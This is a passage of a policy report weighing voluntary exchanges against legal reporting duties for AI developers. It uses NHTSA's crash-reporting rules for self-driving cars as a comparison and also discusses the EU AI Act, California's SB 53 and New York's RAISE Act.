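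The choice of trusted partners also affects companies that don't build AI. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses, while a competitor has to wait. The public can't see who the partners are or how they are chosen. The Transportation Department never explained its choice of proving grounds either, but it did publish the list.

Foreign governments may also lose out. The order gives American officials their 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, so UK AISI would have to wait if it counted as one. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed sharing with foreign governments among the questions that secrecy had left unanswered. This could matter a lot to Britain, whose testers depend on developers' consent, because developers may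 hesitate to consent if they fear upsetting the American government.

### Officials who depend on the companies they test

Agencies can also become too close to the companies they test. Anthropic has offered the government computing power, staff, and evaluation tools that the government can "apply across the field". CAISI has a small budget and lacks some skills, so it would have good reason to accept. But it would then rely on Anthropic's engineers and equipment to test Anthropic's models. It might also judge OpenAI's models with tests that Anthropic wrote, which could unintentionally favour Anthropic's strengths.

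The trade can go wrong without bribery. An official who needs a company's computers next month may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result this month. The FAA's inspectors became too friendly with Southwest Airlines even though they had legal power over it, and CAISI has no such power over AI developers. Officials may also hope to work for a developer later, since the people best qualified to test a model are often the ones developers most want to hire.

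The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears the opposite imbalance: that an administration that controls releases will extract concessions from developers. Both problems can happen at once. A company that supplies the testers may get gentle treatment on safety while the White House presses it on something else, such as military use or the political views its chatbot expresses.

Congress could remove much of CAISI's dependence on developers by giving it money to buy its own computing power. This would cost little compared with building a single leading model. If CAISI still used developers' tools, it could take them from several companies and have outsiders check the tools for bias. It could also separate the staff who negotiate with a developer from those who grade its model, and assign both groups to a different developer every year or two.

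## Exchange compared with a legal duty to report

A government that can require data has little reason to offer privileges for it, so the case for an exchange depends on what data a legal duty would miss or take too long to get. Self-driving cars are the closest comparison, because NHTSA tried voluntary reporting in 2020 and made crash reports compulsory a year later.

### Voluntary and compulsory reports on self-driving cars

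In June 2020 NHTSA launched the AV TEST Initiative, a website with a public map of self-driving tests. Nine companies and eight states signed up at first, and by mid-2023 the initiative had 19 states and 38 other participants, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*. Companies could post their routes, the number of vehicles and photos of them.

NHTSA gave mixed accounts of what the site was for. In *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative*, the agency said it provided data on "safety performance". But when a truck drivers' association asked for mandatory safety data in 2023, NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2023) that safety information was outside the project's scope. It also conceded that entries could become outdated, because a company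 might finish a test and never update the map.

The Standing General Order of June 2021 requires the companies it names to report certain crashes. It covers both self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that need an attentive driver. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| | AV TEST Initiative | Standing General Order |
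|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 57 participants by mid-2023, including 19 states | 108 companies in 2021, 106 in 2026 |
| What they supply | Where and how they test | Crashes, with a description of each |
| Estimated work per company | 48 hours a year | About 175 hours a year |
| What it had yielded | A public map | More than 2,700 crash reports by late 2024, which influenced 10 investigations and nine recalls |

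AV TEST isn't a fair test of an exchange, because it offered companies little except publicity and asked for no safety data. It shows what a government gets by relying on companies' promises. A more generous exchange might have done better, but AV STEP, which would have offered exemptions, never opened.

The duty gave NHTSA information it had lacked. The agency had previously learned of crashes from the news, the police, or companies that chose to call. According to Carrier Management, two former NHTSA employees told Reuters that the reports were pivotal to investigations that led to recalls of Tesla's driver-assistance features in 2023. Some of those recalls might have happened anyway, but probably later.

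The reports also reveal patterns that no single crash would show. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorted 1,493 crashes of self-driving vehicles. Among cars and other light vehicles, rear-end collisions were the most common, and in 97% of these the other vehicle hit the self-driving one. This could mean that self-driving cars are careful, or that they stop when other drivers don't expect it. NHTSA would have struggled to notice this pattern from news stories about the worst crashes.

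### What the crash reports leave out

A company must report a crash only once it has received notice of it, so a company that collects less data has less to report. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the collection to detect crashes. It learned of one death from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month.

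Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by mid-October 2024, partly because it has more of the cars covered by the reporting rule on the road and partly because it receives crash data from them in real time. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data collection may report more crashes for that reason alone. A similar rule for AI would make a developer that logs everything its agents do look worse than one that keeps few logs, unless the rule also required developers to keep those logs.

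Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential, including the description of what happened. Tesla redacts its reports so heavily that they reveal almost nothing about most crashes, according to an Electrek analysis cited by TechSpot. NHTSA can read the full text, so the redactions mainly affect outside researchers.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, which let the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimate that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies with the worst records have the least reason to publish.

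### How the order changed in 2025 and 2026

The order barely survived the change of president. In late 2024 a team working on car policy for the incoming Trump administration recommended scrapping it, calling the data collection "excessive". Tesla disliked the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping Trump win. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which doesn't represent Tesla, also called the order burdensome.

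The administration kept the duty to report crashes but reduced what companies must report. The Transportation Department stressed in April 2025 that only the paperwork would change, according to *The Trump administration is so hell-bent on winning the self-driving car race* (Condon, 2025). That slightly understated the change, because the amendment also exempted some minor crashes. A self-driving company no longer has to report a crash that causes less than $1,000 of damage if another vehicle hit its car and nobody was hurt. Companies have five days to report serious crashes and until the following month to report most others. They no longer send monthly reports when they have no crashes to report, and usually only one company reports each crash.

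These cuts seem mostly sensible. IIHS's researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records before they could use the older data. NHTSA received reports of 517 self-driving crashes and 787 driver-assistance crashes between June and December 2025. The agency said its discussions with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue the order for three years without further changes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319. In it, the agency rejects requests to add near misses, mileage and independent verification because they would add to the burden or delay reports. But according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash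 Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency is also preparing a replacement regulation that may require mileage and fleet numbers.

### Legal duties on AI developers

NHTSA could impose its order quickly because Congress had already given it the power to require any person to report on vehicle safety. No American agency has an equivalent power over AI models. The Biden administration tried to get around this in October 2023 with an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, the law that IFP wants to use to get turbines to its compute zones.

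The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-teaming, but they didn't have to hand over the model. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would make these reports quarterly. It hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

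Developers now have duties in Europe and California, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Do government testers get the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That they are developing one of the most advanced models, and serious incidents; documents on request | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, if the AI Office demands it for an evaluation |
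| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |

The EU's duties are the broadest. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now get access to a model and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations that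 include the source code.

The Act grants a power to investigate, but it doesn't require developers to submit every model for government testing before release. UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards went much further than the Act requires.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures it thought went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the Act. In the United States, a developer that declines the federal framework does not have to give the federal government an equivalent report.

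Signing the code is itself a small exchange. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each new advanced model, normally by the time they release it. In return, the Commission focuses its supervision on whether they follow the code, and it can consider their commitments when it sets a fine.

California's summaries of internal risks are probably the most useful part of SB 53, because they cover the unreleased models that worry Stix and colleagues. The incident rules are narrower. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's best model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt. Both state laws also require large developers to publish their safety plans.

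### Coverage, honesty and cost

The main advantage of a duty is that it covers companies that would decline an exchange. Suppose eight careful developers each have a 5% chance of having a serious flaw, and two careless ones each have a 30% chance. If only the careful developers accept an exchange, the government gets data from 80% of the developers but can expect to see only 40% of the flaws.

The American framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and China doesn't care about that, a person familiar with the framework told Axios. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* also points out that many of the best open models are Chinese, so excluding open models leaves out many Chinese developers. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and it doesn't exempt the most advanced open models. But the European Commission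 may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European office.

A large fine for breaching a legal duty can also take the place of a lost privilege in the honesty condition. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million. Hiding a flaw to avoid a $10 million delay would then cost the developer more than it saved, on average, if the chance of being caught was above about 1.7%. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for one hidden flaw, but even a tenth of it would deter the developer if the chance was above about 17%. SB 53's fines are too small to have this effect.

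Compulsory reports of existing data also take little work. The 19,208 hours NHTSA expects equal about ten full-time jobs across the industry. Even a modest privilege for one AI developer could be worth more than the cost of that work. But a duty works less well when the government needs a company's help as well as its records. Although a law can make a developer hand over a model, it can't easily make the developer's engineers meet testers every week, build prototypes for them and suggest where to look.

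### Speed, politics and changes of administration

An exchange can start sooner than a legal duty where the government lacks the authority to require reporting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it took more than five years to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose models. California's SB 53 was much faster, taking effect about a year after its introduction.

A US federal duty to report would probably need a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to authorise an approval system for AI models, and that even then an agency's normal procedures might be too slow for the technology. A duty to report would be easier to defend in court than a power to block a model, but the 2023 order shows how fragile such a duty can be without a clear law to support it.

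Companies usually prefer an offer to a duty, so an exchange should be easier to pass. But for self-driving cars, the same administration that withdrew AV STEP, an exchange, kept the compulsory crash reports, even though a major donor's company opposed them. By then NHTSA's staff were using the reports in investigations, and the administration could have been blamed for the next fatal crash if it had scrapped them.

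A duty isn't always more durable than an exchange, though. The 2023 reporting rules and the land leases in Executive Order 14141 both depended on presidential orders that the next president revoked. The crash order is authorized by an act of Congress, but NHTSA could still repeal it without asking Congress. An exchange written into a signed lease might outlast either kind of order.

### Whether exchanges prepare the way for rules

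Officials who have never seen a developer's incident records don't know which ones to require. One argument for starting with an exchange is that it lets them find out with little effort. They could ask three developers for different kinds of reports, see which ones led to a warning or a fix, and then write a short rule that covers only those. California might have avoided requiring 12 years of disengagement counts from self-driving car companies if it had first tried collecting them from a few.

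A government can also learn from a legal duty to report. NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times, and it based its 2025 cuts to the reporting requirements on which reports had led to follow-up. It could do this because the order was easy to change, unlike an act of Congress. Compulsory data also gives a better picture of the industry, whereas rules based on volunteers' data may suit companies that were already careful.

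The stronger objection is that companies come to expect something in return for their data. If a developer receives a privilege worth $5 million a year for its incident reports, it would lose that amount under a law that required the reports without compensation, so it has a reason to lobby against one. It may also hold back information that it used to share voluntarily, in the hope of getting a privilege for it. CAISI already gets early access to models without granting anything specific in return, and it could lose this goodwill if it started granting some developers privileges for the same access.

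### A required minimum with privileges for more

A government could require every developer to report a minimum amount of data and offer privileges only for data beyond that. The United States already has a rough version of this, since states require incident reports while CAISI negotiates access to models. But nobody designed these two arrangements to fit together, and CAISI has few privileges to offer.

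The legal minimum should cover data that officials can define precisely and that a careless company would most want to withhold. This would include the existence of any model above a set threshold, serious incidents, and all results from a short list of agreed tests. It should also require companies to keep logs, so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

The government would offer privileges in exchange for things that are harder for developers to provide or that need their active help, such as three months of access to a model with reduced safeguards, early prototypes, or their engineers' time. In return, a developer might get its grid connection a year earlier. If it refused, it would wait longer for electricity, but the government would still learn about its incidents through the legal duty to report. Even after using up its privilege, a developer could still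 be fined for hiding incidents.

The government would have to resist keeping the legal minimum low to leave itself more to trade for. One safeguard is to set an end date for each exchange. For example, the government could offer privileges for a new kind of report for three years, then either add the report to the minimum or stop asking for it. Developers would know from the start that the exchange was temporary, so they would have less reason to see its end as a broken promise.

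The minimum duty also needs a way to cover open models from foreign developers who ignore it. A government could place part of the duty on domestic cloud companies that sell access to these models. These companies couldn't supply the developers' internal records, but they could run the agreed tests and report incidents among their customers.
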